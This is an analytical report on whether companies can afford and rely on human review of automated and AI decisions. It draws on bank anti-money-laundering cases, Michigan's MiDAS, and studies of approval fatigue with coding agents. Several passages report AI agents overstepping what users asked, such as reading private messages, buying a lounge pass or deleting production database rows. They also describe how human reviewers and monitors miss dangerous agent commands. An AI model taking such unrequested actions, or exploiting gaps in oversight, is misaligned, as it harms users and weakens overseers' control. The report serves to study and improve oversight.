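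The 65% that passed to a person is a share of standard problems only. These made up less than 6% of all chats in the experiment, so the AI finished only about 2% of all chats alone, while Klarna's AI handled two-thirds. The companies gave their systems different work, and the Alibaba system is now more than two years old, so neither number is a general rate for AI customer service. A firm that quotes such a rate should say which chats it counted.

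### Customers who cannot reach a person

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Chatbots in consumer finance* uses complaints about banks and other financial companies to describe what happens when escalation is missing. One customer tried to make a card payment on the day it was due, but the virtual assistant kept repeating itself and the customer expected a late fee. Another wanted to dispute a debt with a company where they had no account, and the chatbot kept telling them to log in. A third heard repeatedly that the company would open a dispute, but the dispute never appeared. The CFPB calls these repetitive exchanges "doom loops".

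Complaints can't show how common these problems are, and many of the chatbots in the report were much simpler than today's. But the incentives it describes remain. The CFPB cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per conversation. A bank that charges a customer a $30 late fee collects about as much as it saves on 43 conversations.

The report was research and gave nobody a right to a human agent. In August 2024 the Biden administration announced that the CFPB would start work on a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button. The CFPB had not issued the rule when the administration left office in January 2025. Its new leadership withdrew dozens of older guidance documents in May 2025.

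In a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers in early 2026, 87% said it was essential to be able to reach a human when a company uses generative AI for support (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*). Half said such AI made their interactions easier, so most were probably not asking companies to get rid of it.

Doom loops also make a company's statistics look better. If customers give up before reaching a person, the escalation rate falls and the chatbot appears to have solved their problems. Alibaba's count of customers who return within a week is a useful check, but it misses people who never try again. A firm could phone a few hundred customers whose chats ended without a handover and ask whether they got what they needed.

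### People who do not know they need help

People normally contact a call centre because they know there is a problem. Many people harmed by an AI product do not know, so a right to reach a person is no use to them because they have no reason to ask for one. If a chatbot tells a customer that the return period is shorter than it is, the customer may keep a faulty kettle and never complain. A job applicant whom a hiring filter wrongly rejects will probably assume that someone else was better qualified.

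Call centres are therefore good evidence that firms can offer human help on request, but much weaker evidence that they can find hidden mistakes. Medicare's test calls are the most useful practice to copy because they don't depend on anyone complaining. A regulator could ask a shop's chatbot about returns and compare the answers with the shop's written policy. Testing a hiring filter this way is harder because the regulator would need job applications that experts judge the same way.

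Call centres also mostly serve paying customers, while many people use AI products for free. Suppose one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked for a person each week, and each request took the four minutes of attention that Taobao's workers give a chat. OpenAI would need about 2,800 agents, who would cost roughly $230 million a year at $40 an hour. If one in a hundred asked, it would need 28,000 agents and $2.3 billion, about 9% of the annualised revenue it had reached by February 2026. Nobody outside the company knows which rate is more realistic, but OpenAI could find out by offering human help to a small random group of users for a month.

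## Comparing with fraud and money-laundering review

Banks cannot rely on complaints to find money laundering, because nobody involved will complain. They have to search through far more transactions than people could read, so they use software to select the ones people examine. US law requires banks to report what they find.

The number of people a bank needs to review transactions depends on how many its fraud software passes on to them. Fraud models are nevertheless a popular example of why people can't keep up with AI, as in Kazim's remark about millions of transactions an hour.

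### From score to report

Software approves or declines a card payment within moments, which leaves almost no time for human review. People usually get involved when a shop holds an order or a customer disputes a charge. Money-laundering review is much slower. A US bank generally has 30 days to report suspicious activity after it first detects the relevant facts.

U.S. Bank, the fifth largest in the country at the time, used software called SearchSpace. Each month it scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer, and it used 22 separate rules to detect suspicious patterns. A transaction that crossed a threshold produced an alert. An investigator then examined the account, sometimes asked the customer's branch for an explanation, and cleared the alert or escalated it. If the bank suspected a crime and at least $5,000 was involved, it had to file a suspicious activity report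 with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

The threshold therefore controls how much work investigators get, and raising it can hide a staff shortage.

### U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank set its thresholds to suit its staffing, according to the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The bank's parent company accepted that statement as accurate in 2018.

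In 2004, on the software vendor's advice, the bank set the scoring system to produce a fixed number of alerts a month. By 2009 it had cut that number from 1,500 to 500, even as the bank grew. The bank also capped the six rules that produced the most alerts. Without those caps, the usual justification for limiting the scoring system would have been sensible, because it was that investigators should concentrate on alerts from the rules, which were more likely to reveal something. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers triggered alerts for wire transfers, though some may have been counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

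For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In December 2009 the officer in charge of money-laundering controls warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". He expected 47% more suspicious activity reports than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff. He asked again the following April, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

The bank also had direct evidence of what it was missing. From at least 2007, investigators reviewed samples of cases that fell just below the alert limits. By October 2009 they had tested 47 cases in that year's monthly checks, and 17 had led to reports. The officer gave this as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. In November 2011 an employee reported rates of 30% to 80% for the four rules tested over the previous year. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) puts the average at 50%.

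Staff who set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, and fewer than half of the customers in it had done so.

After joining in July 2012, a new officer ordered an end to the cap on scored alerts. Staff replaced it with a fixed score cutoff chosen to produce about the same number of alerts, and the monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. Anyone who looked only at the settings would have seen what looked like an ordinary risk threshold.

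The bank later reanalysed six-month periods of old transactions without the limits. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering $719 million. The alert limits accounted for 1,528 of those reports. Most of the others came from money transfers that the bank had not monitored and high-risk customers it had not properly investigated.

#### The penalties and the reasons for them

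Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) puts the total penalty at $613 million. The bank forfeited $453 million to the United States and paid $75 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), its main regulator, and $70 million to FinCEN. The remaining $15 million went to the Federal Reserve. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but counted the parent company's payment to prosecutors towards it.

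The $613 million covered the limits on alerts and also prosecutors' charge that the company failed to report Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal payday lending business through its accounts.

The authorities expected U.S. Bank to set thresholds according to risk, test them, and employ enough people for the resulting work, but not to investigate every transaction. Instead, the bank had decided how many people to employ and then limited alerts to what those people could handle. FinCEN had already warned the industry that it considered such limits reckless, and an OCC examiner had repeatedly given the bank a similar warning.

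The chief compliance officer made the case worse by concealing the alert caps, removing references to them from a presentation for the chief executive. Geoffrey Berman, the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, said in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* that the bank had run the programme "on the cheap" and used hard caps to make it look as though it worked.

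By 2018 the bank had 228 people whose jobs included investigating alerts, about seven times the 32 investigators it had in 2012. The two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the bank clearly could have hired more people. At $40 an hour, another 196 full-time staff would cost about $16 million a year.

### Testing below the threshold

An AI company can run the same test on any system that scores cases and sends the highest-scoring ones to people. The company takes a random sample of cases that scored just below the threshold for review, mixes them into the normal queue, and counts how many need action. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are from the sample, because they may take less care with cases that scored below the threshold.

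Suppose software scores chatbot conversations from 0 to 100 and sends everything at 80 or above to a person. That produces 3,000 cases a week, of which 600 need action. Another 2,000 conversations a week score between 75 and 79, and nobody reads them. The company samples 200 of these and finds that 30 (15%) need action. With a sample of that size, the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%, so the company is missing roughly 200 to 400 cases a week that need action in that band.

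It then samples 200 of the 4,000 conversations that score between 70 and 74 and finds that only four need action. The table assumes six minutes per review and 30 productive hours in a 40-hour week paid at $40 an hour.

| Score | Cases a week | Cases needing action | Reviewers | Cost per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or above | 3,000 | 600 | 10 | $27 |
| 75–79 | 2,000 | about 300 | 7 | $37 |
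| 70–74 | 4,000 | about 80 | 14 | $280 |

The company already pays $27 to find a case above the threshold, so it would struggle to explain why $37 is too much for a similar case just below it. It could reasonably stop at 75 if the harm is minor, but even $280 is cheap for finding a $5,000 fraud. The $280 figure is very uncertain because it depends on four cases, and the real cost could plausibly be from about $110 to $1,000. A larger sample would narrow that range.

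The next step is to find out why the threshold is at 80. Suppose traffic has doubled since last year, but the company still has ten reviewers who receive 3,000 cases a week. If the mix of conversations and the software's scoring have stayed the same, somebody must have raised the threshold. A company may have a good reason to raise it, such as better software that gives harmful conversations higher scores. In that case, few cases in the band just below the new threshold should need action. If 15% still do, the company probably set the threshold to fit the number of reviewers. Its records of past thresholds, staff numbers and weekly alerts should make this fairly easy to check.

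A small sample can be enough when the problem is large. With 17 reports from 47 cases, U.S. Bank's true rate was probably at least 22%. But the rate just below the threshold may not apply further down, so it is safer to sample one band at a time. Only 9% of the extra alerts in U.S. Bank's later analysis led to reports, compared with 30% to 80% in its tests. The tests covered cases close to the limits, while the later analysis went further down and included other gaps in monitoring.

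Someone outside the review team should also receive the results, so that the team's managers cannot quietly stop an embarrassing test. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised periodic checks on the thresholds in its detection software. This test would be one way to do those checks, and publishing the results would help outsiders judge whether the company has enough reviewers.

### TD Bank

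In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, agreed to pay $3.1 billion over failures in its money-laundering controls. Prosecutors said senior executives had enforced a budget rule known inside the bank as the "flat cost paradigm" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). FinCEN set its own penalty at $1.3 billion, its largest against a bank, and said TD had failed to report about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions.

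FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes the effects of the rule. TD has admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admits nor denies the rest of FinCEN's account. From 2017 to 2019, TD's assets grew while its spending on money-laundering controls stayed roughly flat. Two officials responsible for those controls sometimes listed keeping to the flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments.

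More than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review in 2018. In 2019, a senior executive questioned whether the programme had enough resources. The global head of money-laundering controls responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

TD also prevented new alerts from arising. When staff wanted to update the list of high-risk countries in the monitoring rules, managers approved only changes that would not increase false alarms. Staff could therefore remove countries that had become safer but could not add new high-risk ones. Adding every high-risk country to the rules for cash machines would have raised monthly alerts from those rules by more than 250%.

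The International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence* reports that between 2018 and 2024 the bank's automated system applied no rule to 92% of transactions, which made up 74% of the total value. Many were low-risk, but the bank had no good way to tell how many. A below-threshold test would not have helped, because unmonitored transactions have no score. Finding such gaps requires a random sample of all transactions, including the unmonitored ones.

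TD's experience also shows why a staffing estimate should include the work that reviews create. As investigators worked through the backlog, they recommended closing more accounts. Until about the summer of 2019, one person reviewed the requests to close retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting for closure received more than $5 billion.

When TD planned a new monitoring system, it estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff. Once regulators were investigating, it nearly doubled the number of these staff in six months. Such rapid growth may lower quality, though. When TD used contractors to reduce the earlier backlog, employees complained of "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent work" that created more confusion.

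### Online orders reviewed by hand

Online shops use human reviewers too, mainly because fraud costs them money. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* surveyed 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud for merchants in 37 countries in late 2025. On average, merchants screened 21% of orders by hand, down from 25% in 2024. They declined 18% of the orders they screened.

These figures are averages of merchants' own estimates. The share of all online orders that a person checks is probably well below 21%, because large companies handle so many of them. The members of one industry group, most of them large companies, screened 83% of orders with software and reviewed fewer by hand than other large merchants did.

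Visa does not say how long each review takes. A five-minute review would cost $4.44 at the same wages and hours as before. If reviewers declined 18% of the orders they checked, the merchant would spend about $25 on reviews for each order it stopped. If every declined order were fraudulent, this would be worthwhile for a merchant that loses $500 on a stolen laptop but not for one that loses $10 on a phone case. If half the declined orders were from honest customers, the cost per fraud stopped would double to about $50, and the merchant would also lose the honest sales.

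The share of merchants who called minimising operating costs their top priority in fraud management rose from 10% in 2024 to 29%. Just over half of all merchants expected spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years. The share of accepted orders that turned out to be fraudulent rose from 3.0% to 3.5% in a year. Less manual review may have contributed, but the survey also included more merchants from Europe and Latin America than before, so the two years aren't fully comparable.

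### Michigan's automated accusations

U.S. Bank's software found suspicious cases that nobody investigated. Michigan's unemployment agency had the opposite problem, because it often used software to decide that people were guilty as well as to find suspicious cases.

From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. It compared claims with employers' records and sent claimants questionnaires when the two seemed to conflict. It often spread a person's wages evenly across a three-month period, so someone who lost their job after one month could appear to have been earning while claiming benefits. If a claimant didn't reply, sometimes because the questionnaire had gone to an online account they no longer used, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, plus interest.

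The agency later reviewed 62,784 of these fraud findings. Of the 40,195 that the system had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 with some human involvement. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong, affecting roughly 40,000 people. By 2017 the state had repaid about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that human involvement helped, but doesn't prove that it did. The agency did not assign cases to people at random, so the cases they handled may have been easier to get right. An error rate of 44% is also still very high. "Some human involvement" could mean very little, and a worker who accepted the system's calculation of weekly wages without checking it would repeat its mistake.

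The state could have afforded proper review. An hour should often be enough to ask an employer which weeks somebody worked. Spending that long on each of the 62,784 findings would have required about 22 people over those two years. At $40 an hour, they would have cost about $3.3 million, compared with the $41 million the state paid in refunds and the settlement.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, now recommends more caution to the state agencies it hopes to sell to. Its *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* suggests letting an AI agent approve routine benefit renewals but sending denials, unusual cases and low-confidence cases to a caseworker. In its example, the agent can renew someone's food assistance by itself only if it detects no change in income and is at least 92% confident. Amazon therefore sells human approval steps for decisions that could take away a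 family's benefits, despite Brandwine's doubts about people who have to click "approve" all day.

This design would have prevented MiDAS from accusing people without a human decision, but not necessarily the errors that people made. The 92% is the software's own confidence score, so an agency would still need to check how often the software is right when it reports that score.

### How similar AI companies are to banks

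Banks have a legal duty to look for suspicious transactions, and regulators can make them go back and search again. U.S. Bank's staff knew about the problem for years, but the bank made major changes only after the OCC started asking questions. Most AI companies have no comparable duty to search for harm, so they can stop a below-threshold test without anyone outside the company noticing.

Financial losses are also easier to measure than most harm from AI. When a stolen card pays for a laptop, the cardholder will probably dispute the charge, and a bank must resolve the dispute by a legal deadline. The shop then learns that its software or reviewer made a mistake. But someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect the advice with what happened later. Money laundering is more like the chatbot case, since a bank may never learn whether an account it cleared belonged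 to a criminal.

Another advantage is that banks can often delay a transaction. An AI company can also delay a refund or the deletion of a database, but a person in crisis may need a reply immediately. In that case, the company can send the reply and have somebody review the conversation afterwards, as banks do with most suspected money laundering.

Many alerts also prove false. About 91% of the extra alerts in U.S. Bank's later analysis led to no report. When an investigator clears an alert, the customer may never know, and the bank mainly loses the investigator's time. But lowering the threshold for reading private chats would intrude on many more harmless users, so an AI company has a better reason than a bank to tolerate some missed cases. If that is why its threshold is high, the company should say so openly.

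AI agents that spend money are probably the closest match to banking, because the company using them can hold a payment and count its losses. In Exterro's example, an agent pays refunds of up to $500 without approval. Staff could check 200 refunds between $400 and $500 and count how many were wrong. If many were, the company should lower the limit, particularly if customers have learned to ask for $499.

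## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

A company may accept that it could hire enough reviewers but argue that hiring them would be pointless because they would approve most of the bad cases anyway. A seeded test, which hides known bad cases among the real ones, can settle that argument in a way that staffing estimates can't.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic ran such a test on its coding agent, Claude Code, before changing how the agent asks for permission. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode" by default. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones, so users no longer approve every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the evidence for the change.

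A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

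| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it let through, probably because commands that the classifier rated harmless often looked harmless to the testers too.

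Those six extra catches would be expensive. If each session had 50 prompts and each prompt took ten seconds, the testers would have spent 146 hours on the prompts. At the wages and productive hours assumed earlier, that time would cost $7,800, or $1,300 per extra catch. Every session in the test contained a dangerous command. If only one in a hundred real sessions did, each extra catch would cost $130,000.

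The test also gives some of the best direct evidence of approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who click fastest.

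Even if fatigue caused the whole fall, it explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved 83% of the dangerous commands, so regular breaks would not have solved the problem.

### Why people miss errors before they are tired

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

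The average understates the effect of the errors, because half of the suggestions in the error group were sound. Doctors in that group put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, against 90.5% in the other group. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, they were right in about 62% of the cases with errors. On that assumption, the planted errors lowered their accuracy by nearly 30 points, but they still got most of those cases right. Some of them may never have seen the bad advice, since only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

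Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

People also miss things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates in real searches as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

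All of this applies to someone approving an agent's actions, because the agent has already proposed the answer and nearly every prompt is harmless. In ordinary work, dangerous commands presumably come up much less often than once per session, so Anthropic's 13.6% could even be too high for real users.

### Single commands and whole plans

The 13.6% figure may also be too low. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so an approved mistake could not delete anything they cared about. Their main task was coding, and the prompts interrupted it, whereas reviewing cases is the main job of a fraud investigator or content moderator. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Anthropic says customers on its team and enterprise plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

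An approval rate from real use shows that a reviewer is inattentive only when it is combined with a seeded test. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic treats as a sign that many click without reading. But if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts.

The settings people choose are better evidence that they find the prompts useless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that automatically approves some commands, and most of those rules allow almost anything.

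The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that they read plans, but it doesn't prove that they would notice a dangerous one, since they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do, while a permission prompt often contains a single line of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products on the market are this bare. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script. Approving it permits whatever the script contains.

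Experienced users may be shifting from approving an agent's actions in advance to monitoring the agent as it works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often.

#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to sessions in auto mode, all from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model graded each session for how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

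This comparison avoids the artificial setting but has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and a careful developer may keep manual approval on because the work is risky. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have caused the same amount of harm per session. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates or say how often people agreed with the model's grades.

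There is good evidence that a classifier protects most users better than approving commands one at a time does. This doesn't show that people are useless reviewers in general, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Conditions in which people catch more

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts would help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request cannot spot the problem.

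Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, presented in one of four designs. With a short description of the action, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The last design contained the same facts as the log but put the consequence in one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and volunteers approved 24%. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, but the overall fall from 55% to 24% is large.

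The better prompts took more time and produced more false alarms. The median decision took 33 seconds with the last design, compared with 16 for the short description, and volunteers rejected 14% of harmless requests instead of 8%. If ten requests in 10,000 were unsafe, the best design would, at those rates, catch about three more of them and reject nearly 600 more harmless ones. With unsafe requests that rare, people would probably reject fewer harmless ones but also miss more unsafe ones.

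In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects in code that an agent had written. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed. Their confidence was a nearly useless guide to whether they had succeeded, because they rated it at least four out of five in 79% of the failures. A visible failure made them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after one, and only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between.

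In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry spent about 11 minutes supervising an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of these overreaches.

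| Study | How common the problems were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 14% |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | A third of tasks had a hidden defect | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Half of requests | 45% |
| Yan, approving each action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best design | Half of requests | 76% |

The tasks and people differ too much for a direct comparison, but the range is wide enough to rule out a fixed human limit. It also supports a company's critics less than it seems to, because problems were far more common in the tests behind the four higher results than they are in most real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial checking tasks, and these studies used them too. None of them tested a trained reviewer with good information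 and plenty of time who was looking for rare errors in work that matters.

### Twice the code with less human review

One company's records show what can happen when real reviewers become overloaded. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes), within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026. By then, the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21.

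People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while software reviewed 84%, up from 19%. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before.

The company's total volume of pull requests roughly tripled, so the absolute numbers look different from the percentages. People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many received no human review.

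Despite this, developers did not later revert, or undo, a larger share of changes. That is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. We would also expect this result if most human comments had never been catching serious defects, or if the software had taken over that job well.

Reverts are a crude measure, though, because a developer reverts a change only after noticing a problem and deciding that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. Counting reverts therefore misses a security hole that nobody finds for a year, or code that works today but that no one at the company understands. He and colleagues note that reverts miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability. They also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes soon after merging AI-written changes and found no sign of it, but that check was coarse because they couldn't see which files a fix touched.

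The percentage of changes that are reverted can also stay flat while the total number of bad changes grows. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer's reverts rose by a factor of 1.4, even though reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes. Giving the company's human and automated reviewers the same planted defects would show much more directly what the company lost, if anything, when people stopped reviewing changes.

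The decline in human code review may be widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from early 2024, in data covering at least 54,000 merged pull requests a quarter. Larger code changes could explain some of the drop, since reviewers may write a similar number of comments on a longer change.

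### Proposed redesigns and whether they work

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, drawn mostly from research on older kinds of automation. Agents could ask less often and present related actions together, and software could do the checks that need no judgement. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could require breaks, rotate people between tasks, and make sure that reviewers do not benefit from approving. Passi and Singh concentrate on what reviewers need to do the job at all. They want builders to make it easy to trace an agent's result to the steps that produced it, and employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to intervene.

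Neither group tested its proposals as a package, but there is evidence on several of the parts.

Giving reviewers better information has the strongest support, from Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Passi and Singh also describe a case in which a reviewer could not have caught an error without it. An agent in a biology laboratory was supposed to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies, but it used the speed of a single fly, which happened to be close to the true average. The answer passed the laboratory's automatic check, and researchers found the mistake only by going through the agent's steps. But giving reviewers all the records isn't enough, because the records can be very long. In another of Passi and Singh's examples, five cooperating agents exchanged 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

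It is more doubtful that asking people for approval less often helps. Yan had a second group write standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted activity the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who were asked to approve every action.

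This was mostly because of how people responded when the assistant asked for approval. The rules group chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Perhaps having written the rules made them feel safe. Not every approval was a mistake, since nearly everyone in both groups was happy for the assistant to phone the airport about a flight. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group later, so the comparison was not fully random. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will use the attention they save.

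Evidence that training helps reviewers catch errors is mixed. The Pakistani doctors' course did not protect them from planted errors, although there was no untrained group to show how much worse they would have done without it. Feedback on a person's own mistakes looks more promising. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done, though some of that improvement may have come from practice.

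#### Planted errors as a remedy

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, and giving reviewers who miss one a break or more training. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where screening machines project fake weapons into images of passengers' bags.

Planting errors may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes, and only one display in ten contained a T. The students found more real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and told them the answer afterwards. False alarms stayed at about 1–2%. Later experiments suggested that this works because people come to expect targets, and that it mainly helps them find targets similar in appearance to the planted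 ones. So planting fake refund scams would probably not help a reviewer notice an agent about to delete a database.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted errors gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each scan. Some other remedies, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at, have failed in visual search experiments.

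Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers this closely is workplace surveillance. A manager could use the results to punish people, and reviewers could learn to look for the tests instead of real errors.

### How to run a seeded test

A company that says its reviewers catch little should be able to show results from its own product. The test has five steps.

1. Collect known errors from past incidents and near misses. Include some that the software missed, and some where the result looks right but the method was wrong. Specialists should agree beforehand on what a reviewer ought to do with each.
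2. Slip them into normal work at a low rate, such as 2% of cases, and make sure that approving one cannot set off a real action. Tell reviewers that tests happen, but not when.
3. Record the time spent on each case and the approval rate. If reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, attention may be slipping. Reviewers' own confidence is a poor substitute for either measure.
4. Run the software on the same cases. Count what the person caught, what the software caught and what either caught, and do the same for false alarms on harmless cases.
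5. Randomly give some reviewers a lighter workload or better information, and repeat the count.

Suppose a hypothetical company has 40 reviewers who approve an agent's refunds. It gives half of them 200 requests a day each and the other half 20, and plants errors in 2% of the requests in both groups. It keeps the rate equal because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. The busier group sees 400 planted errors in a five-day week, while the other group takes ten weeks to see that many.

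| Of 400 planted errors | 200 requests a day | 20 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by software | 320 | 320 |
| Caught by a person | 80 | 240 |
| Caught by either | 328 | 368 |
| Added by the person | 8 | 48 |

At 200 requests a day, reviewers catch only eight errors that the software misses, so the company could fairly say that its approval gate adds almost nothing. At 20 requests a day, they catch 48 of the 80 errors that the software misses, so the workload was the problem. If they had still caught only eight, Brandwine's doubts about approval gates would be well supported for this task, and the company should look for a different kind of oversight.

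The company could get down to 20 requests a day per reviewer by employing ten times as many reviewers or by having software choose which tenth of the requests people see. If the software chooses well, bad requests will also make up a larger share of what reviewers see, which should make them easier to catch.

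## Designing tiered review, where software selects the cases

In tiered review, software or junior staff clear most cases and pass the rest upward, as banks and social media platforms already do. Whether a company can afford this depends mostly on the software's false-alarm rate. The review protects people only if the software also misses few of the cases that need attention, and its miss rate is much harder to find out.

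### How many cases reach people

Software flags some harmful cases correctly and some harmless ones by mistake, and people have to look at both:

cases for people = all cases × (harm rate × catch rate + harmless rate × false-alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of harmful cases that the software flags, so the catch rate and the miss rate add up to 100%.

If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, a filter with a 90% catch rate flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. If its false-alarm rate is 0.4%, it also flags about 40,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 40,900 cases a day. At five minutes each, that is about 3,400 hours of work, enough for about 570 reviewers who each do six productive hours. The company would have to employ about 800 reviewers to cover days off, since the chatbot runs every day.

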